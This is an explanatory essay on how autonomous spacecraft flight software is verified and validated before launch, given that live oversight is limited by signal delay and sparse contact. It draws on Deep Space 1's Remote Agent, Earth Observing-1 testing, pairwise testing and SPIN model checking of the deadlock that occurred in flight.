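# Verification and validation of autonomous flight software as a substitute for live oversight

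## Why a distant spacecraft has to be judged before it acts

Flight software consists of the programs that run on a spacecraft's computers and command its hardware. On most missions, people on Earth choose the commands and the flight software carries them out. Autonomous flight software also chooses some of the commands itself. NASA (2021) defines autonomy as a system's ability to reach goals without external control. Before engineers let such software control a spacecraft, they test the software, run it in simulation and sometimes analyse it mathematically. They call this work verification and validation.

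Engineers have to judge a distant spacecraft before it acts because they can do very little afterwards. Live oversight means that a human watches a system as it acts and can stop or correct it in time to matter. On Earth, this makes up for a lot of imperfect testing. *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* (Pecheur, 2000) points out that nuclear plants, power networks and assembly lines are highly automated but still rely on human operators when something goes wrong. The operators of a distant spacecraft may learn of a problem only after it has run its course.

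### Distance and silence

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 186,000 miles (300,000 km) per second, and no better antenna will hurry them. NASA's *Space Communications* puts Mars about 35 million miles away at its closest and about 250 million at its farthest. Dividing distance by speed gives the one-way delay:

- nearest: 35,000,000 ÷ 186,000 ≈ 188 seconds, or 3.1 minutes
- farthest: 250,000,000 ÷ 186,000 ≈ 1,344 seconds, or 22.4 minutes

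(NASA's rounded figures for the one-way delay, 4 and 24 minutes, are slightly higher than its distances imply.) A correction from Earth takes a round trip, because a report of the problem has to arrive before anyone can respond. Oversight therefore lags by about 6 to 45 minutes, plus the time people need to decide what to do.

The Perseverance rover needed about seven minutes to get from the top of the Martian atmosphere, where it was travelling at 20,000 km per hour, to a standstill on the ground, and hundreds of events had to happen on time along the way, according to NASA's *Perseverance Rover's Entry, Descent and Landing Profile* (2021). Even if Mars had been at its closest and controllers had answered instantly, a command could have reached the rover before touchdown only for a fault in about the first 44 seconds of the descent. But Mars was 204 million km away on landing day, according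 to Spaceflight Now's *NASA rover reaches Mars on mission in search for signs of past life* (2021), so a signal took 11.3 minutes each way. When the first sign of atmospheric entry reached Earth, the rover had already been on the surface for about four minutes.

The delay was longer still when the Curiosity rover landed in 2012. ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* gives it as 13 minutes 48 seconds, so a question and its answer would have taken nearly 28 minutes, about four times as long as the landing. ESA's own orbiter, Mars Express, was circling the planet at the time, and its controllers had loaded all of its commands in advance because of the delay.

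Live oversight is limited not only by signal delay but also by how rarely a spacecraft is in contact with the ground, even near Earth. Earth Observing-1 was a NASA imaging satellite in low Earth orbit, where signals arrive almost at once. But *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, by Cichy, Chien and colleagues, reports that a typical spacecraft in such an orbit has eight ten-minute opportunities to communicate per day. That is under 6 percent of the time, with gaps of nearly three hours if the contacts are evenly spaced. Some deep-space missions make contact only once a week or once in several weeks. Contact is limited partly because the large antennas are few and expensive to use, and partly because a planet can block the signal. *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, by Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998), explains that Cassini's designers had to plan for the probe to brake into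 orbit around Saturn without any help because the planet would block its signal.

New Horizons, which flew past Pluto in 2015, is an extreme current example. In June 2026 it woke from 321 days of hibernation using commands its operators had sent the previous July. NASA says the operators sent no commands during the hibernation and received a weekly status beacon. The signal confirming that the probe was awake took 8 hours and 52 minutes to arrive. If a beacon had signaled a problem, a reply could not have reached the probe until nearly 18 hours after the beacon left it.

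Even during a contact, operators see little of the spacecraft's state. Storage and downlink are limited and telemetry is expensive to process, so, as Cichy and colleagues note, operators have even less information than the onboard software, which itself has little. They also can't count on learning from a lost spacecraft and trying again. Earth Observing-1 cost more than $100 million, and the next suitable alignment for a planetary mission may be years away.

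### Sequences and goals

Operators traditionally control a spacecraft they cannot steer in real time with a command sequence, which lists commands in order and gives the time each should run: open the instrument cover at 14:02, start recording at 14:03, stop at 14:15, close the cover at 14:16. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues describe a large, highly skilled team that builds each sequence to satisfy every known operating constraint. Because the sequence is written in advance, people can review it before it runs. On Earth Observing-1, for example, a reviewer could find each command that switched an instrument on, find the matching command that switched it off, and confirm that the two were close enough together to keep the instrument from overheating.

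Muscettola and colleagues put the ground crews of missions like Cassini at 100 to 300 people for the entire mission, mainly, they say, because crews must be able to respond to extraordinary situations. The small crew that ran Sojourner, the rover that landed on Mars in 1997, found two months of operations so taxing that fatigue led to commanding errors and lost science.

Engineers who write a command sequence have to guess what state the spacecraft will be in when the commands run. They can add prepared responses for things that might go wrong, but failures combine, and there are soon too many combinations to write a response for each. Muscettola and colleagues say that programmers of conventional flight software usually make simplifying assumptions, such as that only one thing will fail at a time. The resulting software is brittle or inefficient, so humans stay in the loop.

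The alternative is to send the spacecraft goals. For Deep Space 1, a NASA technology probe launched in 1998, one goal was to take asteroid pictures for navigation for two hours every two days, give or take six hours. The goal didn't specify when the probe should turn or when the engine should stop so that the camera could work. Onboard software determined those details from a model of the spacecraft and information about current conditions. With this approach, operators still decide what they want done over a given period, but they no longer decide what happens at each moment. They are poorly placed to make those decisions because they don't know the exact conditions on board.

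Reviewers can no longer check the sequence itself, because it doesn't exist yet when they do their work, and the software may be able to write a great many. Reading the plan once the software has produced it wouldn't quite be the same check, because a Deep Space 1 plan deliberately leaves choices open. It sets out a range of acceptable behaviours, and another program picks among them while the plan runs. Nayak and colleagues acknowledged that spacecraft engineers saw a risk in software that could make up new, untested sequences in response to the unexpected.

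When the onboard planner started work on 17 May 1999, the team saw from telemetry that it was searching for a plan along a different path from the one they had watched in ground tests, although the conditions were supposed to be practically identical. The file of asteroid goals on the spacecraft differed from the file on the ground test computer, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem from the one the team had tested. The plan it produced was correct, and Nayak and colleagues count the episode in the software's favour because it coped with a late change of goals. That seems fair, but the team discovered the mismatch only because they happened to be watching.

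Reviewers have to read samples of the software's commands. On Deep Space 1, engineers responsible for each subsystem reviewed the commands that the software had issued in simulated runs of the expected scenarios, and the team automatically checked those commands against the flight rules. The Earth Observing-1 team gave their software old imaging requests and compared its sequences with the ones human operators had written for them. If two commands came out in a different order from the operators' version, the software's model of the spacecraft might be missing a constraint. Both methods are good ways to find mistakes, but they don't show what the software will do in situations outside the sample.

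Pecheur explains that with a conventional controller, a human expert chooses the response to each situation as it arises, so testers only need to exercise the available responses. An autonomous program implicitly contains a response to every combination of events that might occur, and tests can cover only a small part of these combinations. *Verification of Autonomy Software*, a presentation by Pecheur, Lindsey and colleagues, adds that the cycle of command and response lasts seconds or minutes for a controlled system and days to years for an autonomous one.

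### The Remote Agent

NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory built the Remote Agent, the goal-driven software on Deep Space 1. Pecheur calls its flight in May 1999 the first time AI software controlled an operational spacecraft. The software had three main parts. The planner used a model of the spacecraft to schedule activities that would meet the goals for the coming period, which a small module called the mission manager selected. The executive broke those activities down into commands, sent them, and checked that each had worked. If one hadn't, it could try another method, and if the whole plan failed, it put the spacecraft into a stable standby state and requested a new plan. The diagnosis part, Livingstone, compared the sensor readings with its own model's predictions, inferred which component had probably failed, and suggested a recovery to the executive. During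 the flight experiment, the team simulated a camera switch stuck in the "on" position. The executive couldn't turn the camera off as the plan required, so the planner produced a second plan that left it on.

### What a watching human does

Live oversight involves noticing that something is wrong, deciding what to do about it, and correcting it. Lin and Logsdon (2026) make nearly the same division in *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, a poster from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. They say that onboard autonomy transfers decisions, monitoring and failure response from operators to the system.

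Assurance before launch is meant to replace the decisions a controller would otherwise make during the flight. An engineer who studies a simulated landing judges in advance, for a whole class of situations at once, whether the craft's actions are acceptable in those conditions. Nobody can notice or correct a fault before it happens, so sensors, diagnosis software and backup responses on board have to do those jobs. Engineers can test this equipment before launch, but only against the faults they think to try.

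How much ground controllers can do about a fault depends on how quickly it does harm compared with the round-trip signal time. During the Remote Agent's flight, they could switch the software off with a single command. On the second day it stalled because two of its tasks were each waiting for the other. Controllers noticed that the engine had not shut down on schedule, gathered information, and stopped the experiment. They had hours to do this because the spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger. If a lander's software had stalled the same way halfway through descent, the lander would have hit the ground before anyone on Earth knew about the fault.

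### The terms of the trade

For thermal reasons, operators could not run Hyperion, an imaging instrument on Earth Observing-1, for more than 19 minutes at a time. Written down precisely, that limit becomes a specification, a statement of what a system must or must not do, against which engineers can check it.

Verification checks that the software meets its stated requirements, for example that it can never issue commands that leave Hyperion on for 20 minutes. Validation checks that the requirements and models fit the real task and the real world, for example that 19 minutes is the right limit and that the instrument heats up as the model predicts. In Pecheur's summary, verification asks whether a program "does things right" and validation whether it "does the right things". Both are needed because software can meet a requirement perfectly when the requirement itself is wrong. Pecheur counts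 any mechanised check as verification and uses validation only for human review. On Earth Observing-1, engineers and operators with three years' experience of flying the satellite did that review, checking the models for wrong parameters and assumptions.

Fault protection is onboard software that rejects dangerous commands and puts the spacecraft into a safe state. If a sequence told Earth Observing-1 to point its instruments at the sun, fault protection would abort the turn. If a sequence ran the power down too far, fault protection would shut off the science instruments and turn the craft to collect as much sunlight as possible. Cichy and colleagues did not consider fault protection foolproof, and they wanted their software never to need it.

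A testbed is a ground copy of the spacecraft's computer and surroundings, and some are more faithful than others. The most faithful ones for Deep Space 1 combined a flight computer with spare flight hardware and ran no faster than the spacecraft. The least faithful used an ordinary processor, simulated everything else, and ran seven times faster.

The state space is the set of all configurations that a system can reach. Thirty independent on/off switches have 2<sup>30</sup> configurations, a little over a billion. A testbed that tried one configuration every second would need 34 years to try them all, and a typical spacecraft has thousands of components.

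## Choosing tests when the cases cannot all be run

The team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) that wrote the autonomous software for Earth Observing-1 calculated what it would take to test every case. They described a test by 36 parameters. Of these, 22 gave the satellite's state at the start, such as whether an instrument's cover was open, and 14 gave the work ahead, such as how many images to take and when. Cichy and colleagues allowed each parameter just two values, one normal and one for a failure, and ignored anything that might change during a run. That still makes 2<sup>36</sup> combinations, and each run took a few hours. At two hours each:

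68,719,476,736 × 2 hours ≈ 137 billion hours ≈ 15.7 million years

Splitting the runs among the team's twelve workstations would cut this to 1.3 million years. A later account of the project, JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, lists 16 parameters for the work ahead instead of 14, which quadruples the total. The report puts the team's capacity at about 2,400 runs, or one for every 29 million combinations in the smaller total.

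The Remote Agent team had faced the same problem a few years earlier. Both teams kept their tests close to a baseline scenario, looked for small sets of tests that would cover every pair of parameter values, and ran most tests on cheap, low-fidelity testbeds and only a few on high-fidelity ones.

### Variations on a baseline

Operators usually know roughly what a spacecraft will be doing. Earth Observing-1 would normally take five images before sending its data down, because its recorder could hold no more. It would turn towards the target before each image and turn back afterwards. The team built a baseline scenario from regularities like these and varied its parameters.

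The Remote Agent team started from two baseline scenarios. In the 12-hour scenario, meant to build confidence within the project, the software would carry out a plan made on the ground and leave the engine off. In the six-day scenario, it would make its own plans and run the engine. The testers then varied the goals, the timing of faults and the responses from the rest of the flight software.

Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, say that this approach gives high confidence near the baseline and very low confidence for other sets of goals. They think the risk is reasonable if the baseline changes slowly and is fixed well before flight. On Deep Space 1, the baseline was still changing less than three months before the flight. At the beginning of March 1999, the project told the team to keep the camera on, because of concerns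 about temperature, and to run the engine for only about 12 hours. The team had to replace the six-day scenario with a two-day one.

### Covering every pair

The planner could fail by producing an incorrect plan or by producing no plan within its time limit. The testers described its inputs with 20 parameters, including the time at which the plan should start, the health of the camera and the length of the spacecraft's turns. They expected that many bugs would depend on a single value or on two values occurring together. In pairwise testing, every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of every other parameter. With three parameters of two values each, four tests are enough:

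| Test | Camera switch | Camera healthy | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | yes | short |
| 2 | off | no | long |
| 3 | ready | yes | long |
| 4 | ready | no | short |

Any two columns contain all four possible combinations. Running everything would take eight tests, so the saving here is small, but it grows quickly. For Earth Observing-1, JPL considered 38 parameters with five values each. There are 703 ways to choose two of the parameters and 25 ways to set each two, which makes 17,575 combinations to cover. A separate test for each was impractical. But a single run sets all 38 parameters and so covers 703 of these combinations at once, and the team planned to get the number of tests below 100. (It could never go below 25, because any two of the parameters have 25 combinations between them.)

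When a pairwise test fails, it can be hard to see why, because the test differs from the baseline in many ways. The Remote Agent team therefore added tests that changed only one value at a time. They had 126 pairwise tests, 119 single-change tests and 22 tests of the planner's interfaces. (That makes 267, though Smith and colleagues give the total as 289.) Their count of the bugs makes it possible to compare the methods:

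| Type of bug | Found by single-change tests | Added by pairwise tests | Found in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

Pairwise tests helped little in finding incorrect plans but helped much more in finding cases where the planner ran out of time. Smith and colleagues suggest that several constraints acting together often cause such cases, so changing a single value is less likely to expose them. They also expect that testing every combination of three values would find fewer new bugs than testing pairs did. Their figures aren't enough to tell whether this is right, because they include only known bugs. The team had no objective measure of the planner's reliability when they delivered it.

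More computing power would not have helped the team much. One round of testing took 5.6 work-weeks of human effort, of which running the tests took only 0.1. Testers spent three weeks updating and debugging the tests, largely because the planner's inputs and interfaces kept changing, and another week and a half reviewing results. A program checked each plan against requirements written in formal logic. The team wrote these requirements separately from the planner's model, because checking the model against itself would have achieved little. Spacecraft experts reviewed an English version of the requirements. The program could identify which requirement a plan broke, but a person still had to work out why.

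### Cheap testbeds and faithful ones

The most faithful testbeds for Deep Space 1 were slow and in heavy demand. On one of them, the Remote Agent team completed ten runs in four weeks. They wanted to test about 200 variations of the planner's goals and starting state, which would have taken 80 weeks at that rate.

Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, describe the rule the team followed instead. Each test went to the most available testbed whose result they could reasonably expect to hold on the better ones. This produced a pyramid, with many tests on crude simulators at the bottom and a few on flight hardware at the top:

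- On the cheapest testbeds, the team ran the 200 planner variations, tried the diagnosis software on hundreds of likely failures, and put the whole system through 20 more scenarios.
- On a testbed with a flight computer and the project's official simulators, they ran six scenarios covering the likeliest and most damaging failures. They found no bugs there.
- On the testbeds with spare flight hardware, they ran the normal scenarios and a handful of safety tests. In one type of safety test they made the software use up memory, processor time and downlink on purpose.

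The simulators at the bottom could skip long idle periods, and a tool ran the tests unattended overnight. The team repeated the full set, which took about a week, after each major release. Nayak and colleagues report that they found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months this way. Developers fixed many others while putting the system together, often without reporting them, which is partly why formal testing on the better testbeds found so few bugs.

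The Remote Agent sent the same commands and could receive the same range of replies on every testbed, with only the realism of the replies differing, so the team could expect results to carry over. That is a good argument for testing the planner's choices on a cheap machine, but a weaker one for testing for faults that depend on the underlying computer. As the software moved towards the final spacecraft configuration, the team kept finding that functions needed by Lisp, its programming language, were missing or behaved differently. In flight, the software stalled because of a race condition, a fault that appears only when concurrent tasks happen to run in a particular order. The team had never seen it on the ground, despite thousands of opportunities for it to occur.

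### Failures outside the test set

By the end of 1998, testers had filed 211 problem reports on the planner, most of them from pairwise testing. In 1999, developers found new problems outside the formal tests and submitted 22 change requests. In most of these cases, the planner was working correctly but couldn't find a plan in time because its search kept undoing earlier choices and trying others. This worried the team because it could easily happen after a fault, when the spacecraft would be in standby waiting for a new plan.

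One cause was the testers' mistaken belief that turns took at most 20 minutes. They had tested six durations, from 30 seconds to 20 minutes, but real turns could take more than an hour. A long turn leaves less time for everything else, so the planner could have to solve much tighter problems than any in the tests. Better combinations of the six values would not have helped, since none was long enough. This was a failure of validation because the testers misunderstood the spacecraft.

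Shortening the scenario from six days to two also made planning harder. The longer scenario had spare time between activities, so the planner could usually add one without disturbing the others. Without it, the planner had to revise its earlier choices much more often. Smith and colleagues write in one place that the new goals exposed no new bugs, but in another that the compression caused new failures to find a plan. Nayak and colleagues' account supports the second statement.

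Another failure depended on the combination of how long the ion engine took to start, how soon the next period for navigation pictures began, and how long the spacecraft needed to turn from its thrusting position to the first asteroid. Developers found it by luck while integrating the software. Pairwise tests cover every combination of values for any two of these quantities, but not every combination for all three. The camera table above, for example, has no test with the switch ready, the camera healthy and a short exposure.

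Testing every combination of three values might not have exposed the failure either, because all three quantities are continuous. Suppose the planner gets stuck only when the engine start and the turn together leave between one and four minutes before the pictures are due. If testers use multiples of five minutes for all three quantities, the time left over is always a multiple of five minutes, and none of their tests will trigger the failure. They would need to use the equation that connects the three quantities to choose values. The Remote Agent testers had mostly chosen values by intuition, or taken a high, a middle and a low one.

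With the flight approaching, the team didn't have time to redo the whole test set for the two-day scenario. They concentrated on when the software might have to make a new plan, since a fault could force one at any moment. They first designed the scenario to avoid the known harmful combinations whenever replanning might begin. Then they used their knowledge of the planner's model to work out by hand which start times would change the structure of the plan. For instance, a plan that begins just before a period for navigation pictures might include the pictures, but one that begins just after would not.

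The team found 25 of these boundary times and wrote 88 tests with plans that started at, near or between them. Plans that start between the same two boundaries should all have the same structure, so one test can reasonably represent many start times. I think this is a much better reason to choose a value than its position in the middle of a range, but it depends on the engineers having found all the boundaries. The tests exposed two more bugs. They also showed that the planner would fail at about 0.5 percent of possible start times, or roughly 14 minutes out of 48 hours. The team prepared procedures for continuing the experiment if that happened.

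### When a fix is riskier than the bug

Throughout 1998, the Remote Agent team looked for bugs to fix. From January 1999, anyone who wanted to change the software had to submit the proposal, down to the specific lines of code, to a change control board of senior project members, who discussed it and voted. The board received 66 requests and rejected 18, or 27 percent. It became stricter as the flight approached, rejecting 8 of the last 20 requests and 6 of the last 10. The Deep Space 1 project later set up its own board to review the team's changes.

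The team had reason to leave a known bug in the spacecraft's software, because any fix would make the program slightly different from the one they had tested. To be confident that the fix had broken nothing else, they would have had to repeat the tests, including the slow ones on the faithful testbeds, and they had less and less time for that. If they left the program alone, they at least knew what was wrong with it and could often choose goals and settings that wouldn't trigger the bug.

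The project applied the same reasoning during the flight. After the software stalled, the team wrote a patch and tested it overnight, but the project did not send it because it had not been tested enough. The team thought the fault was very unlikely to recur in the remaining six hours of the experiment, and prepared a procedure in case it did.

Avoiding a bug's triggers works best in a short experiment with goals that people choose in advance. Operators can do it for six hours or two days, but it gets harder as the software runs longer and its goals become more varied. Earth Observing-1's software, which eventually ran full time, went through a series of releases in flight, and JPL found that anomalies were generally more frequent after a new release.

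### The Earth Observing-1 campaign

The Earth Observing-1 team had little time and money for testing, so they concentrated on safety. They could tolerate a missed image but not damage to the satellite. Each test case covered seven days of operations. For each parameter, the team defined a nominal value, an off-nominal range that was still acceptable, and extreme values representing failures. For example, the satellite nominally spent 30 minutes of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. Other durations from 25 to 35 minutes were off-nominal, and anything outside that range was extreme. The testers paid particular attention to the edges of these ranges.

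JPL points out that all but one of the tests designed to cover the parameter values include something off-nominal or extreme, so they provide little evidence about ordinary operation. The team therefore also ran the baseline scenario and cases with randomly drawn values, most of them close to nominal. In another set of tests, the simulator changed the satellite's state partway through a run, sometimes in ways unrelated to any command the software had sent.

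The team did most of the runs on ordinary workstations, which could test the software's model of the satellite but not its timing. Because the simulator ran faster than real time, they simulated more than six years of operations in the first six months, which is equivalent to only a little over 300 of the seven-day cases.

The team cleared a new version for flight only after it had run without an identified failure for:

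- one simulated year on the workstations
- one month on single-board computers that used the flight operating system
- one week on the flight testbeds, which ran the satellite's own flight software

The requirement is shortest for the most realistic testbed, because the more realistic testbeds could not run faster than real time. Testing would usually have missed a timing fault that appeared only on the flight processor and only about once a month.

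The testers also needed a reliable way to tell whether a run was safe. On the workstations and single-board computers, a simulator checked the software's activities against the constraints in the planner's own model. If someone had entered the limit for the Hyperion instrument as 29 minutes instead of 19, the planner would have scheduled 29 minutes and the simulator would have accepted it.

To catch mistakes of this kind, the team built a safety monitor without reference to the models. It read only the commands the software issued and tracked each safety rule on its own. For Hyperion, such a monitor can record when the instrument is switched on and report a violation if no command to switch it off follows within 19 minutes. The team treated every violation as a high-priority defect. But the monitor's rules came from the same safety review as the constraints in the models, so a hazard the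 reviewers overlooked would have been missing from both.

By July 2005, after 22 months, the software had experienced about 25 anomalies in flight. Many were minor, but four caused the mission to lose images. JPL notes that the team built the software as an experiment, without the full testing usual for operational software. The most common cause was an error in the model of the satellite. JPL says that testing missed many of these errors because the mission had no high-fidelity testbed and the simulators were based on wrong assumptions about how the satellite behaved.

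Yet the same report rates the flight testbeds as high-fidelity. They had the right processor and flight software but no instruments, so another program simulated the instruments' responses. In flight, the real instruments received the command to start recording several seconds later than in the ground tests. The delay mattered because an image normally took only eight seconds. After several more flights of the experiment confirmed the delay, the team changed the model to send the command earlier.

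## Model checking and the deadlock on Deep Space 1

The instruments on Earth Observing-1 repeatedly responded late, so engineers could confirm the delay and correct their model. A race condition is harder to catch because a slight change in timing can make it disappear. The race condition that stalled the Remote Agent in flight had never appeared on the ground. Yet two years earlier, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had used model checking to find nearly the same fault in another part of the program. In model checking, a computer searches the whole state space of a finite model for violations of a stated property.

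### Why tests miss races

Flight software usually runs several tasks at once. On a single processor the tasks take turns, and a program called the scheduler switches between them. Each task carries out its own steps in order, but the scheduler can switch at almost any point, so the steps of different tasks can mix in many ways. Two tasks, A and B, with two steps each can run in six orders:

AABB, ABAB, ABBA, BAAB, BABA, BBAA

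If one task has m steps and the other has n, a run has m + n places to fill. Choosing which m places belong to the first task settles the whole order, because each task's own steps have a fixed sequence. The number of possible orders is therefore

(m + n)! / (m! × n!)

The steps of two ten-step tasks can interleave in 20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756 ways. Adding a third ten-step task raises the number to about 5.6 trillion.

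Testers can't work through these orders one by one, because they don't normally control the scheduler. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the order depends heavily on the surroundings, such as the operating system and the other tasks running. If those stay the same on a testbed, thousands of runs may produce the same few orders, and the spacecraft may then produce one that no testbed did.

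### How a model checker works

The Ames researchers used SPIN, a model checker for programs with concurrent tasks. The user first describes the program in SPIN's modelling language, PROMELA, as a set of processes that share variables and send each other messages. A state of the model consists of the step each process has reached and the value of every variable. SPIN can search all the states only if there are finitely many, so the model cannot include a variable that can grow without limit.

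SPIN begins at the model's starting state, takes one possible next step, stores the resulting state and continues from there. Wherever more than one process could move next, it eventually tries each of them. When it reaches a state it has already stored, it goes back to the last choice with an untried option. The search therefore covers every order in which a scheduler might run the processes. *Model Checking for Formal Verification of Space Systems* adds that SPIN is fast because it converts the model into a C program that performs the search.

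Storing the states keeps the search manageable. A ten-step task can be at any of 11 points, either before its first step or just after any of the ten. Two such tasks have 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of points, and all 184,756 orders are routes through those 121 combinations. There are usually more states than this, because the variables can have different values at the same combination of points. But SPIN needs to continue from each state only once, however many routes lead to it. SPIN also skips some routes. If two steps have no effect on each other, for example because each changes a variable that only its own process uses, the result is the same in either order and SPIN can try just one.

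The user also has to define what counts as an error. An assertion is a statement that must be true whenever a process reaches a particular line. SPIN looks for deadlocks without being asked, since a deadlock is a state in which the processes have work left but none can move. For requirements about what happens later, users write formulas in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. One of the properties that the Ames researchers checked has this form:

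□(broken → ◇informed)

The box means "always" and the diamond means "eventually". Whenever a condition that some tasks rely on fails in any run, all of those tasks must eventually be notified. The formula sets no deadline, so a model would pass even if a task was notified a year late that its camera was off.

Only an endless run in which the tasks are never notified can violate this property, because after any single state they might still be notified later. A finite model can run endlessly only by revisiting states, so SPIN looks for a path to a state where the condition breaks, followed by a cycle in which the tasks are never notified. To do this, it turns the negation of the property into a small automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate it, combines the automaton with the model, and searches the combination.

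If SPIN finds no run that violates the property, the property holds for the model. Otherwise it produces an error trace, which lists every step from the starting state to the violation. Engineers can replay the trace repeatedly in a simulator, whereas a race condition that appears once in a test may not recur when the tester tries to repeat it.

### The analysis of 1997

Lowry, Havelund and Penix (1997), in *Verification and validation of AI systems that control deep-space spacecraft*, argued that AI control raised problems that tests for conventionally commanded spacecraft could not address. They proposed applying model checking to the Remote Agent's executive, the part that broke plans down into commands. In April and May 1997, their group at Ames analysed some of the executive's core services, which worked like a small operating system for its tasks.

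A task often needed some condition to hold while it ran, such as the camera being on, and another task might need the camera off. To prevent clashes, a task had to lock a condition in a shared table before bringing it about. A separate database recorded which conditions actually held on the spacecraft. If the camera went off while a task needed it on, the table and the database would not match. A background task called the daemon slept until either one changed, then compared the two and interrupted any task whose condition no longer held.

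The researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model in PROMELA. They kept the operations on the lock table, dropped most other details, and included only a few tasks and conditions. The modeling took about 12 person-weeks, spread over six calendar weeks. Checking the model took about one more week, very little of it computing time. A search typically covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states, lasted between half a second and 20 seconds, and used at most 7 megabytes of memory.

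They checked the formula above and a second property, that every task releases all its locks before it ends, and found five errors. Three could leave tasks running after a condition they relied on no longer held. A fourth violated the second property. The programmers had made sure that a task interrupted during its work would still release its locks, but they hadn't protected the release itself. If the daemon interrupted a task during the release, the task ended and its lock stayed in the table. The fifth error only wasted time by running some code twice.

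All five errors were also in the Lisp program. The Remote Agent's programmers told the researchers that they would probably not have found them otherwise, and that the work had exposed a major design flaw.

### The missed wake-up

One of the three errors that could leave tasks uninformed was in the way the daemon went to sleep. In outline, the daemon repeated these steps:

1. Compare the lock table with the database and deal with any mismatch.
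2. Check whether the event counter has changed since the last look.
3. If it hasn't, sleep until the next event.
4. If it has, note the new value and start again.

An event here is a signal that the table or the database has changed. A signal wakes a sleeping task but has no effect on one that is already awake, so the daemon could miss events that arrived while it was busy with step 1. To guard against this, the programmers made every event also add one to a counter, which the daemon checked before sleeping.

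But the scheduler could switch to another task between the check and the sleep. Suppose the counter stands at 7:

| Moment | Daemon | Rest of the software | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds no mismatch | | 7 |
| 2 | Finds the counter still at 7 | | 7 |
| 3 | Awake, but not running | The camera goes off and a signal goes out; the daemon isn't asleep, so the signal doesn't wake it | 8 |
| 4 | Goes to sleep | The task that needs the camera carries on | 8 |

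If the signal had gone out before the check, the daemon would have found the counter at 8 and looked again. If it had gone out after the daemon fell asleep, it would have woken the daemon. The deadlock can occur only if the signal goes out after the check but before the daemon falls asleep.

A model with one step each for the check, the sleep and the signal has three possible orders, and the one that fails has the signal between the check and the sleep. On a real computer, the gap between those two steps is so short that the scheduler will almost never switch there. SPIN tries every order regardless of how likely it is, so its results don't show how often the fault will occur.

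The researchers suggested putting the check and the sleep inside a critical section, a stretch of code during which the scheduler cannot switch to another task. An event can then arrive only before the check or after the daemon is asleep, and the daemon handles both cases.

### The stall in flight

Telemetry confirmed that the Remote Agent had taken control of Deep Space 1 at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May 1999. The spacecraft was almost 75 million miles away, according to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, so a round-trip signal took about 13 minutes. Around 7:00 the next morning, about 20 hours into the planned 48, controllers noticed that the ion engine had not stopped on schedule. The Remote Agent's executive was blocked, but its other parts were healthy.

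The executive could still respond to simple commands from the ground. Ron Garret, who designed the executive's programming language, recalls in CoRecursive's *LISP in Space* that the team first requested a list of the running processes and what each was waiting for. One was waiting for something that should already have happened. The team then stopped the experiment, with about 70 percent of its objectives met, and identified the cause by late that afternoon.

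Two tasks in the code that executed plans had been taking turns, each waiting for a signal from the other. The first had a loop much like the daemon's. It checked a counter, slept if there had been no new event, and then noted the new value and signalled the second task. In flight, the second task's signal arrived just after the first had checked the counter and before it went to sleep.

This was worse than the daemon's version of the fault, in which any later event would have woken the daemon, and it would then have found the mismatch. On Deep Space 1, the first task was waiting for an event that only the second could send, and the second was waiting for the first, so neither could ever continue.

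Havelund and colleagues report that the fault had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed. Nicola Muscettola, one of the Remote Agent's developers, said in JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) that the software had run about 3,000 times on Earth. If these had been independent trials under flight conditions, 3,000 runs without the fault would have shown with 95 percent confidence that it affected fewer than one run in 1,000. The fault then appeared within a day of the first flight. It seems more likely that the ground runs weren't a fair sample than that this was bad luck. Havelund and colleagues say that testers had not anticipated the conditions under which the fault occurred.

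### Why the patch stayed on the ground

The fix was to add the missing critical section. On Tuesday night the team tested a patch on the testbed with a flight computer and simulated hardware. They also designed, built and tested a new six-hour scenario for the objectives they had not yet met. These included running the engine, responding to three simulated failures, and making one plan while carrying out another. All this took about ten hours. On Wednesday the Deep Space 1 project accepted the new scenario but decided not to send the patch, because the team hadn't tested it enough.

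The scenario and the patch were both produced in a single night, but the team accepted only the scenario because it was a new set of goals, which the Remote Agent was designed to handle. The patch would have changed the program itself, including how tasks waited for each other, where a small mistake can cause another deadlock.

According to Nayak and colleagues, the team based its belief that the fault was very unlikely to recur on its experience with the ground testbeds. That was weak evidence, since testing on the same testbeds had not predicted the first stall. The flight itself provided only one basis for a rate, which was one stall in 20 hours. At that rate, the chance of another stall in six hours would be 1 − e<sup>−6/20</sup>, or about 26 percent. One event is far too few for a reliable estimate, but the figure suggests that "very unlikely" was optimistic.

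Even so, the decision was sensible. The first stall had done no damage, and the team's backup procedure would let them meet most of the remaining objectives if there was a second one. A bad patch could have failed in a way they had never seen.

The six-hour scenario ran on Friday, 21 May, with the bug still in the program. The executive didn't stall, but as the engine was about to start, a message about its state was lost between the spacecraft's main flight software and the Remote Agent. The Remote Agent then had the wrong state for the engine and stopped the start-up sequence. Bernard and colleagues report that nobody had found out why the message was lost. The team had known that the Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages and that resending each value at regular intervals would have solved the problem, but they had considered this outside the scope of the experiment. The error was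 harmless, and the software met the remaining objectives.

Some later versions of the story are more dramatic. In *Very Remote Debugging*, the team fixes the running code in space. Garret remembers the team sending the stalled program an event that freed it to continue through the scenario. He was speaking from memory many years later, and he also remembers signals taking an hour for the round trip, more than four times as long as JPL's distance implies. The accounts that the Remote Agent team wrote soon after the flight are better evidence. According to them, the team stopped the first run, never sent the patch and finished the objectives with a new scenario.

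### The weekend exercise

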